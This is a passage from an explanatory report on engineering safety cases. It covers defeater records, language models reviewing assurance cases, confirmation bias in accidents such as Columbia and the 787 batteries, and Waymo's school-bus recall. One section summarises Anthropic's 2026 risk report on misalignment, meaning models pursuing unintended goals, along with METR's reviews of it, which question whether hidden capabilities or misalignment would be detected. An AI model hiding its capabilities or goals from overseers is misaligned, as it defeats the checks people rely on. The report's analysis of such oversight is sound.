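The same group found that teams also record defeaters badly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for a good record. Its card has fields for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where it applies, and how the team responded, including any residual risk. The group noticed that several published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work", and an author filling in the card has to explain how it would stop working.

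One example card describes a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. When the sensors disagree, for instance in glare near the horizon, the drone can alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The team's remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which isn't possible on every airframe.

The card is detailed enough to reveal two problems that a one-line defeater would have hidden. First, it lists radar clutter as another cause of the disagreement, which moving the camera doesn't address. Second, it reports that manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late and so broke a two-second limit, but that follows only if the rest of the reaction took long enough to make up the difference.

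Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for a drone and a molecular device, and published twelve more from seven systems. They haven't yet studied how other engineers use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its safety case with doubts that are easy to answer and leaves out the serious ones, so the number of resolved defeaters is a poor measure of how good a safety case is.

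### Language models as reviewers

A large safety case can run to hundreds of pages, which a language model can read in minutes. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four assurance cases from the car industry, medicine and computing. They used four review criteria and three styles of instruction, and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. One of the researchers scored the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

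Step-by-step instructions helped a good deal. With these and a sample review, DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall average, 1.95. On the criterion that includes finding defeaters, its reviews scored well for how concretely they explained their points (1.1) but worse for usefulness (3.0). The models could describe a problem in detail even when it wasn't worth knowing about. For example, they reported that supporting documents were unclear when nobody had given them those documents.

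The models also made plain mistakes. In the case for a medical pump, two goals had the same label, and Gemini reported that neither had any support, although one did. All four models overlooked some unsupported goals. When they rated the quality of the cases, their agreement was mostly no better than chance.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are out of date. The study's lack of an agreed list of the faults in each case matters more for future tests, because it means the scores measure whether a review impressed an expert rather than what share of the real faults it found. A better test would plant known faults in a sound safety case and count how many each reviewer catches, with human reviewers for comparison.

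Expert opinion is an unreliable way to judge defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts had low agreement when they rated defeaters written by a language model in an earlier study by Viger and colleagues. The paper proposes an automated score and reports more consistent ratings on two cases, an adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. Consistency is useful for sorting hundreds of drafts, but a consistent score can still rank a serious doubt below a trivial one.

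For now, the safest way to use a language model is to have it raise doubts about a safety argument rather than resolve them. A false alarm takes an engineer a few minutes to check, but a team might stop looking for faults if a model approves the argument.

### When to stop

No team can prove that its list of doubts is complete. Diemert and colleagues observe that listing doubts merely replaces the question of whether the evidence is sufficient with the question of whether the list is sufficient. A team can answer that experienced people compiled the list systematically, but this answer can also be doubted, and some residual doubt will remain.

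The SCSC working group suggests applying a fixed set of guide words to every element of the argument. With 10 guide words and 200 elements, the team has 2,000 prompts to answer, so the search has a definite end and is easy to audit. Completing it shows that the team considered every prompt, but not that its answers are right. For example, someone who has never thought about sunlight on wet roads could apply "other than" to "test results" and write "no concern". The working group accepts that the method relies on a complete set of guide words.

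Bloomfield and Rushby's stopping rule lets the team stop when it has dealt with every doubt it knows of and no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This avoids endless work on trivial objections, but the people who judge whether a doubt is credible are often those who want to finish. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that some doubts concern surroundings the developer doesn't control, and that monitoring the system in use is one way to manage them.

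Two groups that search separately can roughly estimate how many doubts they have missed. If one group finds 20 doubts, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the first group has found two-thirds of the second group's doubts. It has probably found about two-thirds of all the doubts too, which suggests a total of 30. Together the groups have found 25, so about 5 are still missing. The estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that all doubts are equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training tend to find the same doubts, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Including an outsider, such as a driving instructor or a road-maintenance worker, would make the estimate more reliable.

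A team can also shorten the list by claiming less. If it excludes wet roads in low sun from the ODD, it no longer has to answer the undercutting defeater about reflections. But it must then show that the car can recognise those conditions and respond safely, and that claim will have defeaters of its own.

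## How assurance teams miss their own assumptions, and what helps

A team can answer 2,000 guide-word prompts with "no concern" every time and learn nothing. Such teams are often competent and sincerely worried about safety. Accident investigations show in some detail how people like this come to trust a weak argument. There is less evidence on what helps prevent it.

### Confidence out of proportion to knowledge

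In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) distinguish three things safety work can do: make a system safer, for instance by adding a second sensor; improve people's knowledge of how safe it is; and demonstrate its safety to others. Regulators tend to assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. When this assumption is wrong, the activity has probative blindness, meaning it gives people more confidence in safety than its findings about real problems justify. The term applies to one activity by particular people at a particular time, so a fault tree analysis can be probatively blind in one project and informative in another.

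Rae and Alexander looked for blind activities in four accidents. They listed every safety activity in the official reports and supporting documents, then removed those that had another explanation. Some had never taken place, some had changed people's beliefs but nobody acted on them, and others were never meant to reveal anything or had no connection with the accident. In each remaining case, somebody had carried out a specific activity expecting it to provide new information about safety, but the organisation's beliefs had stayed the same.

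In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed in two Boeing 787s, nine days apart. Both times, a short circuit in one cell overheated the cells next to it. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had driven a steel nail through a cell in 2006 to see what a short circuit would do, and concluded from this one documented test that the damage would not spread. The test used a development version of the battery and was run below the maximum operating temperature. The company also scanned every finished battery for defects, but at a resolution too low to show them. The aircraft's safety assessment put the likelihood of a cell venting smoke at less than one in 10 billion flight hours, but cells vented smoke twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400,000 times that rate.

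Thales, which designed the battery system, used GS Yuasa's figures. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. Much of the four organisations' apparent agreement that the battery was safe therefore came from a single nail-penetration test.

In 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested the cement seal of an oil well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure rose again, the seal was leaking. The pressure rose in every test. The crew explained this by a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of. They then ran a different test through a smaller pipe and accepted the result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died.

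Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, pieces of foam insulation had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank during launches. A briefing before the previous shuttle flight gave a 99% probability that no foam would come off the same area. The calculation left out several known foam losses and counted flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights without foam loss. Investigators later estimated the probability of foam loss at 10%. When foam hit Columbia's wing, a software tool predicted dangerous damage. The engineers believed the tool exaggerated and judged the damage acceptable. They still had doubts, but these faded as the result was passed up to the managers, who went ahead with the landing.

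The fourth case is an Australian government programme that paid for home insulation in 2009 and 2010. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil insulation with metal staples. Industry representatives had told officials about similar deaths in New Zealand. The officials then held risk workshops, but the resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety. The officials apparently understood the danger less well after the risk assessment than before it.

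### How bad news disappears

Rae and Alexander found four ways in which these activities failed to change anyone's mind. The examples for a pedestrian detector are invented.

| What goes wrong | In the accidents | With a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis misses the hazard or underrates it | The nail test | Nobody records low sun on wet roads |
| The team blames the test | The pressure tests on the well | The team discards a run with many misses because the camera "must have been dirty" |
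| Bad news has to meet a higher standard than good news | Managers wanted proof that the foam strike was dangerous | A manager asks for more statistics on the failures but not on the successes |
| Doubt gets lost on its way to the decision-maker | The analysis of Columbia's wing | A recall of 98.76% with a lower bound of 96.3% becomes "98.8%, above target" |

Teams are especially tempted to blame the test because tests do go wrong. Suppose a detector falls just short of its target and has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the team finds a reason to discard each failure and runs the test up to five times, the chance of a pass rises to 23%. A team can guard against this by writing down, before the test, what result would count as a failure and what would make a run invalid. It should then apply the same rules to runs that passed.

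Rae and Alexander also suggest seven conditions that make blindness more likely. One is a strong prior belief that the system is safe. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service and had never seen one overheat in this way, and the Deepwater Horizon accident happened on the day of a ceremony for the rig's seven years without a lost-time injury. Another is that people start to care about compliance instead of safety. The others are that success means finding no problems, that managers badly want certainty, that the analysts lack the necessary skills, that they work apart from the designers and operators, and that any problem they found would be hard to act on.

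These claims about causes are cautious hypotheses, as Rae and Alexander say. They chose four well-documented disasters and did not compare them with projects that went well. They believe most of these conditions are common in organisations that build safety-critical systems, so the four cases can't show how much each condition raises the risk.

Their test for blindness also flags sound tests. When a safe system passes a sound test, beliefs usually stay the same, because everyone expected it to pass. It is better to ask, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, whether the evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. The battery scans could not, because a battery with a wrinkled winding would have passed as easily as a perfect one.

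### A safety case written to confirm safety

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Shortly before, a team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, which was old and extensively modified. As Rae and Alexander recount, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people who produced the safety case "embarked on the process believing the Nimrod type was safe". They treated the safety case as a way to document the organisation's confidence in the aircraft, and missed the chance to find out what years of changes had done to it.

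Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Rae and Alexander think he overlooked the confusion this would cause, but agree that the purpose people have in mind affects what they find. The timing of the Nimrod safety case may have mattered as much as its name, because the aircraft was already in service and a serious finding would have contradicted years of assurances and might have grounded the fleet. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly warns that teams who treat a safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after the fact, when it is prone to confirmation bias and can no longer influence the design.

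### Is the safety case itself to blame?

An author using GSN starts with the claim that the system is safe and looks for support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure. Hobbs later cited this work as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. A difference in structure would be only indirect evidence, because two differently arranged arguments can miss the same hazard. A more direct test would be to give groups using different notations the same system with planted faults and count how many faults each group misses.

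In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) doubts that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. He points out that people mean different things by "safety case" and that confirmation bias is hard to define. He argues that assessors see much the same arguments and evidence whether or not the rules call the file a safety case, so any psychological effect should be the same. In decades of teaching logic, he had not noticed the bias systematically affecting trained students, nor had he noticed it in the assessors he worked with.

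Ladkin did see bias that came from vague rules. IEC 61508 lets developers reuse software that has proved reliable elsewhere if they have "adequate documentation" that dangerous faults are unlikely enough. Most people don't know what adequate documentation looks like, and companies then press assessors to accept less than they should. He proposes spelling out what evidence is enough.

His impressions of students and colleagues are weak evidence. His argument about assessors also doesn't answer the Nimrod criticism, which was about the people who wrote the safety case. But he is right that nobody has shown safety cases to be worse than the alternatives. The 787 batteries went through conventional aviation certification, and each reviewer still relied on the one before.

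Ladkin goes too far when he doubts that anyone can identify the bias without knowing the truth. In the same exchange, he described a vicar who approaches a road junction believing that higher powers protect him. Ladkin argues that if they do, the vicar isn't biased and is acting according to the way the world is. But a team that would have explained away any bad result has a poor process even if the system happens to be safe. An assessor can check for this by asking the team what result would have changed its mind.

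In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases, but they found little research on whether safety cases improve safety at all. They want researchers to study how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour and compare them with other ways to spend the same money. Some engineers may well benefit mainly because writing the argument helps them understand their system better. If so, a tool that wrote the argument for them would remove that benefit.

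### What people want, what they write down and what they do

Companies often respond to poor safety work with another checklist. Osborne and colleagues argue that many such fixes fail because nobody first established what was wrong. They compare safety practice as desired (what people believe would make the product safe), as required (what the procedures specify), and as observed (what engineers actually do).

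Suppose a company is testing how well its detector works in low sun, and its procedure requires 2,000 images taken with the sun near the horizon. The testers collect all of them on one dry evening. They have followed the procedure, so a checklist would not help. The company has to rewrite the procedure to require different days, roads and weather. If the procedure already required ten evenings and the testers went out only once, the company would need to find out why. If the budget paid for only one evening, for example, a checklist would not help then either.

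Practice as desired is the hardest of the three elements to establish. Osborne and colleagues note that a company may never have written it down, and that auditors can check whether engineers met a requirement but not whether they shared its intent. Earlier research usually compared only two things, such as work as managers imagine it and work as people do it, so it could miss a gap elsewhere. Osborne and colleagues don't yet claim that their three elements cover everything. They offer a way to investigate problems, but would need a trial to show that companies using it choose better fixes.

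### Reflection, alone and in a team

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), the philosopher Donald Schön described how skilled professionals examine their own thinking, both during their work and afterwards. For example, an engineer about to discard a failed test run might stop when she realises that she would have kept a successful run from the same camera. Afterwards, she might review all the runs she discarded that month and find that nearly all of them were failures.

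*Does team reflexivity impact teamwork and communication in interprofessional hospital-based healthcare teams?* (McHugh, Lawton and colleagues, 2020) defines team reflexivity as the ability to pay critical attention to individual and team practices in their social and contextual setting. The engineer's team might ask why discarding failed runs had become normal, and find that each one leads to an extra form and a difficult meeting. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti's reflective assurance needs both reflection and team reflexivity, because an individual can't correct an assumption that the whole organisation rewards.

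Teams need to turn these habits into specific tasks. They could organise the work like this:

| Practice | Who | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted questions | The author of the safety case, with the engineers who do the work | Ask for occasions when a claim was not true | Before accepting each piece of evidence |
| Separate roles | Engineers who did not write the argument | Look for faults and report them to somebody who is not responsible for the launch date | From the first draft onwards |
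| Outside review | People from other organisations, including some who know the operating conditions | Trace important claims back to the original evidence | While there is still time to change the design |
| Bias training | Everyone who writes or reviews the argument | Practise looking for evidence against their own beliefs | Before the first review, then at intervals |
| Review of assumptions | A named owner for each assumption | Explain why it is still true, or report that it isn't | On fixed dates, and after any change to the design, supplier or ODD |

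The Australian insulation programme shows why teams need to review their assumptions when plans change, as well as on scheduled dates. Officials had assessed the risks of a scheme run by a few large contractors, who would also handle training. In April 2009 the government switched to paying householders, who could hire small firms. A project officer told the risk consultant that many of the original risks had become redundant or changed significantly. The inquiry questioned whether anyone had revised the assessment.

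### When was the process not followed?

QNX, a part of BlackBerry, makes an operating system that it certifies to the highest level of ISO 26262. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six safety cases, each with a GSN version for the auditors and a Bayesian network version, which could express doubt, to convince the company's own safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company switched to eliminative argumentation and asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that this uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier work had missed.

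The company required programmers to publish the results of an automated check for programming errors whenever they submitted a code change for review. In earlier years it had asked whether they did so, and both the programmers' answers and a sample of the records indicated that they did. In 2018 it instead asked whether they could think of any occasion when the process was not followed. Some said that the new results were sometimes missing when a programmer resubmitted code that a reviewer had sent back. This had bothered them for a while, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

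Engineers also questioned the document that tells customers about safety-related bugs and found that it did not always go out on schedule. Managers now check its timing every quarter. Another doubt was that the faults engineers deliberately introduced in tests might not fully represent random errors in real use. The company could not rule this out, so it began making the tests more realistic.

QNX fixed the trivial problems at once. Others would take time to fix and led to 13 concession requests. In each request, QNX told its certification body, TÜV Rheinland, that it was not fully meeting a paragraph of the standard, and set out a plan to fix this.

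This is encouraging, but it is one company's account of its own work, and there was no control group. QNX changed the notation and the questions at the same time, so nobody can tell which helped more. A fresh look with the old method might also have found some of the problems. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes, although they hadn't.

The method is also quick. The programmers' answers suggest that it worked because they already knew about the missing results and needed an occasion to mention them. A company building a pedestrian detector could ask its labellers when they last guessed a label, and might learn within an afternoon that glare was the reason. The question is less likely to reveal a hazard that none of the labellers has noticed, such as low sun reflecting off a wet road.

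### People whose job is to disagree

The people who write a safety case can question their own work only up to a point. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. It also proposes that the team decide which doubts to tackle first by considering how much each would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. For example, a doubt that is likely to be right, would break the argument and takes a day to check should come first.

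No controlled comparison shows how much separate challengers help, but the accidents suggest that a challenger should only have to show that a claim lacks support. The people who say the system is safe should then have to supply that support. Columbia's engineers instead had to prove that the foam strike was dangerous, and some later said they had feared ridicule if they spoke up.

Challengers also need to know about the hazard. The insulation programme had outside risk consultants, but nobody had invited an electrician. The consultants later said that they were not experts in the risks and had only helped the department to identify them. The department said that it had hired them because it was not expert either. For a car with a pedestrian detector, the equivalent might be a review by skilled statisticians who have never driven the route at sunset.

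The 787 battery case shows that several reviews can add little if each reviewer starts from the previous reviewer's conclusion. At least one reviewer has to go back to the nail test itself and ask what temperature it was run at.

### Forty minutes of bias training

Suppose a company claims that every release it approved had passed the low-sun test. An auditor has files on four releases, and each cover gives only one fact: the first release was approved, the second was rejected, the third passed the test, and the fourth failed it. The auditor should open the files on the approved release and the one that failed, since only these could reveal an approved release that had failed. People given this kind of puzzle often choose the approved release and the one that passed, but the file on the one that passed may support the claim and cannot disprove it.

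Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, measured confirmation bias partly with puzzles of this type. They tested 71 people who had contributed to one European country's official risk assessment, and 118 master's students on risk-related courses. Participants answered a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, worked through a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and then answered a second questionnaire with similar questions. The lecture and the case together took about 40 minutes.

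Both groups showed less bias afterwards, but much of it remained. The analysts showed less bias than the students throughout. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a biased answer to every question, the analysts' average never fell below 0.35 and the students' never fell below 0.45.

Everyone received the training, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice with similar questions. Half of the participants answered the two questionnaires in the opposite order, which rules out the explanation that the second set was easier. Only 56 analysts completed both questionnaires. They answered the second in the same session, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement lasted beyond that session.

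The training may also not transfer to a safety case. Participants lost nothing by finding a counterexample, whereas an engineer who finds one may delay a launch and annoy colleagues. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar training did improve decisions in the field. But the Columbia engineers already had doubts about their analysis, and it's hard to see how a lecture would have brought those doubts to the managers' attention.

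They also found that most people considered themselves less biased than average, and that these self-assessments didn't correlate with how biased people were. A company should therefore train everybody, because the people who volunteer won't necessarily be those who need it.

### What hospital teams learned from watching themselves

Hospitals have more experience with team reflexivity than assurance teams do. McHugh and colleagues reviewed 15 studies. In seven, staff practised an emergency or a routine task and discussed it afterwards. In another seven, researchers filmed staff at work and showed them the clips. In the last study, teams from different hospitals observed each other.

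In one case, emergency staff watched films of ambulance crews handing over patients and designed a new procedure. Afterwards, the share of information that got through rose from 50% to 60%, and repetition fell from 67% to 33%. Another emergency department had two or three patient-safety events a year before it introduced team training, then went more than 1,000 days without one. At the old rate, the chance of going that long without an event would be less than 0.5%.

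A third study found that simulations in the emergency department itself revealed one hidden safety threat for every 1.2 sessions, while those in a training laboratory revealed one for every seven. An assurance team might similarly learn more about low sun by riding in the car at dusk than by discussing it in a meeting room.

The review can't isolate the effect of reflexivity, because staff also received practice, instruction and attention from researchers. The studies' quality scores ranged from 40% to 83%, and many described the discussions too briefly for others to replicate them. Some staff disliked the cameras. McHugh and colleagues also cite research suggesting that teams learn more when members feel safe enough to speak honestly. That may be the hardest condition to reproduce in a company working towards a launch date.

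Assurance work differs from hospital work in ways that could matter. A hospital handover takes minutes, happens many times a day and can be filmed, whereas a safety argument takes months and the team may never find out that it was wrong. Assurance teams do have records of discarded tests, changed thresholds and doubts that someone marked as resolved. A team could review a few of these every month and ask whether it would make the same decisions again.

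### Outsiders who agree for different reasons

Reviewers from outside have fewer reasons to believe the developer, but the developer may control what they see and publish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has recently used such reviewers. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues in one section that there is little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It argues this partly on the grounds that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of harm. It also claims that the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong, which serves the same purpose as the assumption in a GSN diagram that engineers have identified every hazard.

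METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that this risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

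For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. These ties did not prevent the October review from being critical, but readers can't tell from one published review what would have happened to a harsher one. The terms for the November review were better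 in this respect. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

In October the reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

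The reviewers' reasons matter more than their agreement, because a more capable model could make the risk high again even if Anthropic changed nothing else. Reviewers of any safety case should therefore write down why they accept its conclusion. If their reasons differ from the developer's, the developer should add those reasons to the argument and list the changes that would invalidate them.

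## Keeping the safety argument true after deployment

A list of changes that would invalidate a safety case is useful only if somebody keeps checking it once the system is in use. In Burton and Herd's contract, a model *M* keeps its guarantee on inputs that meet the assumptions *A*. The argument can fail after release if the world changes so that *A* no longer describes it. For example, Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a San Francisco blackout because they couldn't cope without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The argument can also fail if the company changes *M* with a software update. Finally, driving can reveal a triggering condition that nobody had considered, such as low sun reflecting off a wet road, which means the argument was already false at release.

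Keeping the safety argument up to date is slow. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) observes that teams often keep evidence from development separate from evidence gathered in operation, which leaves them with fragments that are hard to maintain. It cites work by Cârlan and others, who found that people still do most of this maintenance by hand. If revising the argument takes longer than writing the next release, the safety case will always describe an earlier version of the system.

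### Signs that come before the harm

A crash count is a lagging indicator because it changes only after a crash. A leading indicator changes earlier, and a team can find one by asking what it would notice first if an assumption in the safety case stopped being true. If the safety case assumes that 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun, the team can measure that share on every route each week. On the route in the earlier example, where the share was 20%, the team would probably see the difference before a car hit anyone.

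An indicator also needs a threshold at which somebody must act. Suppose a fleet's cars pull away too early from a stopped school bus about once a week. If the company investigates whenever it counts four or more cases in a week, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. A bad update that raises the rate to four a week has a 57% chance of triggering an investigation in the first week and an 81% chance within two. Lowering the threshold to three raises the first-week chance to 76%, but also raises the number of false alarms to about four a year.

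Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti distinguish three layers: the technical system, its operator and the regulator. For a driverless car with a pedestrian detector, the work might divide like this:

| Layer | What to monitor | Who acts | A leading indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical system | Image quality, grip, and whether the car is inside its ODD | The car itself, within seconds | Share of driving close to the limits of the ODD |
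| Operator, using field data | Near misses, hard braking, traffic offences, requests for remote help | Safety engineers, over days or weeks | Events whose cause is missing from the hazard analysis |
| Operator, widening the ODD | Performance on new roads compared with familiar ones | The managers who approve each step | Conditions on the new roads that were rare in the test data |
| Regulator | Operators' reports, complaints and police citations | Officials who can investigate or restrict a permit | Share of incidents that outsiders noticed before the operator did |

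### Monitors and guards inside the car

When a runtime monitor detects that the car has left its safe limits, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down, taking the next exit or stopping at the roadside. The least risky manoeuvre depends on where the car is, since stopping immediately is reasonable in a quiet street but dangerous in the middle lane of a freeway. It can also depend on how many cars do the same thing. If a blackout makes every driverless car in a city stop and wait for help, they may block streets that ambulances need.

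False alarms make monitors hard to design. Suppose conditions exceed the safe limits during one minute in 1,000. A monitor that detects 99% of those minutes, and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of the others, will produce about 11 alarms in 1,000 minutes, and 10 of them will be false. A company that can't tolerate so many needless stops will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. If it does, the safety case should state how many more unsafe minutes the monitor would miss.

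Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers must thoroughly understand any component on which safety depends, and that they can't understand a learned component this well. Engineers should therefore surround the learned component with simpler guards that can stop it from causing harm, rather than try to trust it. Ideally, the guards are conventional software, which the team can assure in the usual way.

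For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs this distance to stop:

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 23 m

A guard could brake whenever something solid is in the car's path and closer than that distance. The guard takes a few lines of code, which engineers can review, test and perhaps prove correct, however complicated the software that normally drives the car is.

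The weak point is that the guard depends on perceiving what is in front of the car. Lidar can locate a solid obstacle with little or no machine learning, but many traffic rules depend on what an object is or signals. A guard that makes the car wait for a school bus has to recognise the bus, its flashing lights and the stop sign that extends from its side. It therefore needs learned perception, which has the same problems the guard was supposed to contain.

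Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and look for ways to trust the guard's perception less, such as using different kinds of perception, adding further layers of defence, and working within very small operating domains, or "micro-ODDs". As with redundant sensors, the benefit depends on the guard and the main system failing for different reasons. If half of the main system's misses come from glare that also blinds the guard, the guard can at best halve the risk.

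### From an incident back to the hazard analysis

Under ISO 21448, the search for unknown hazardous scenarios continues after release. Suppose cars on the evening service begin to brake late for pedestrians. The operator first limits exposure, perhaps by suspending the service around sunset. Its engineers then identify the triggering condition, reflection from the wet road, and add it to the hazard analysis. They treat it like any hazard found before release, changing the design or narrowing the ODD if the residual risk is too high. They test the result and revise the assurance argument before the service resumes.

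ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component's part of this cycle. The team changes the dataset specification to require reflections, collects and labels new images, and retrains the model. It needs a separate set of images for testing, because a model trained on the incident may have learned little beyond that incident. Retraining also produces a new *M*. It can change weights that affect every situation, so an improvement at sunset may bring more misses at night, and the team has to repeat the old tests as well as run the new ones.

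### Widening the domain, and narrowing it again

An operator can start where its safety argument is strongest and add roads, weather and speeds as evidence accumulates. California's permit rules require some of this. According to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, before deploying light vehicles, companies must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and submit a structured safety case. By the failure-free rule, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of dangerous event shows only that it happens less often than about once in 17,000 miles. Such a test can catch gross faults, but most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

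Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes one such expansion. On 21 November 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger ODD, with new areas including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees the passenger service, approved the matching safety plan on 14 August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). If an operator introduces a new city and a new vehicle at the same time, it will be harder to tell which of them caused a bad result.

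Operators can also scale back a deployment. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later it decided on a recall, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the cars can stay in service. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. Later that month, it stopped all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with flooded roads, SFist (2026) reported.

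Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it could narrow the cars' operating domain within hours, whereas an ordinary car maker has to reach thousands of owners. Fixing how the cars behave takes much longer, and the school-bus case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked.

### The school buses

Waymo's cars have features that stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused some cars that were waiting for a stopped school bus to drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This happened only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.

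Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October an internal Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent patch, which reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

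NHTSA had learned of the problem from a media report of a Waymo driving around a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September, near children who were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it considered earlier incidents likely because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, the cars drove roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of patching.

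According to CBT News, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year and had continued to do so after the updates, including on 1 December. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

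In a later case, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, and the National Transportation Safety Board has not yet determined the probable cause (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The November patch changed how the software ranks its priorities, but it could not correct a remote assistant's wrong answer.

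On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the patch. This alone doesn't show that the patch failed. The fleet drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to the end of patching. It has probably driven well over 100 million in the school weeks since then, because the period is longer and the fleet has grown. Most incidents could therefore have come after the patch even if the rate per mile had fallen by 80%. But Waymo's stated remedy was that the cars would stay where they were, so a lower rate would not settle whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA is also looking for the causes of the later incidents.

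### The freeways

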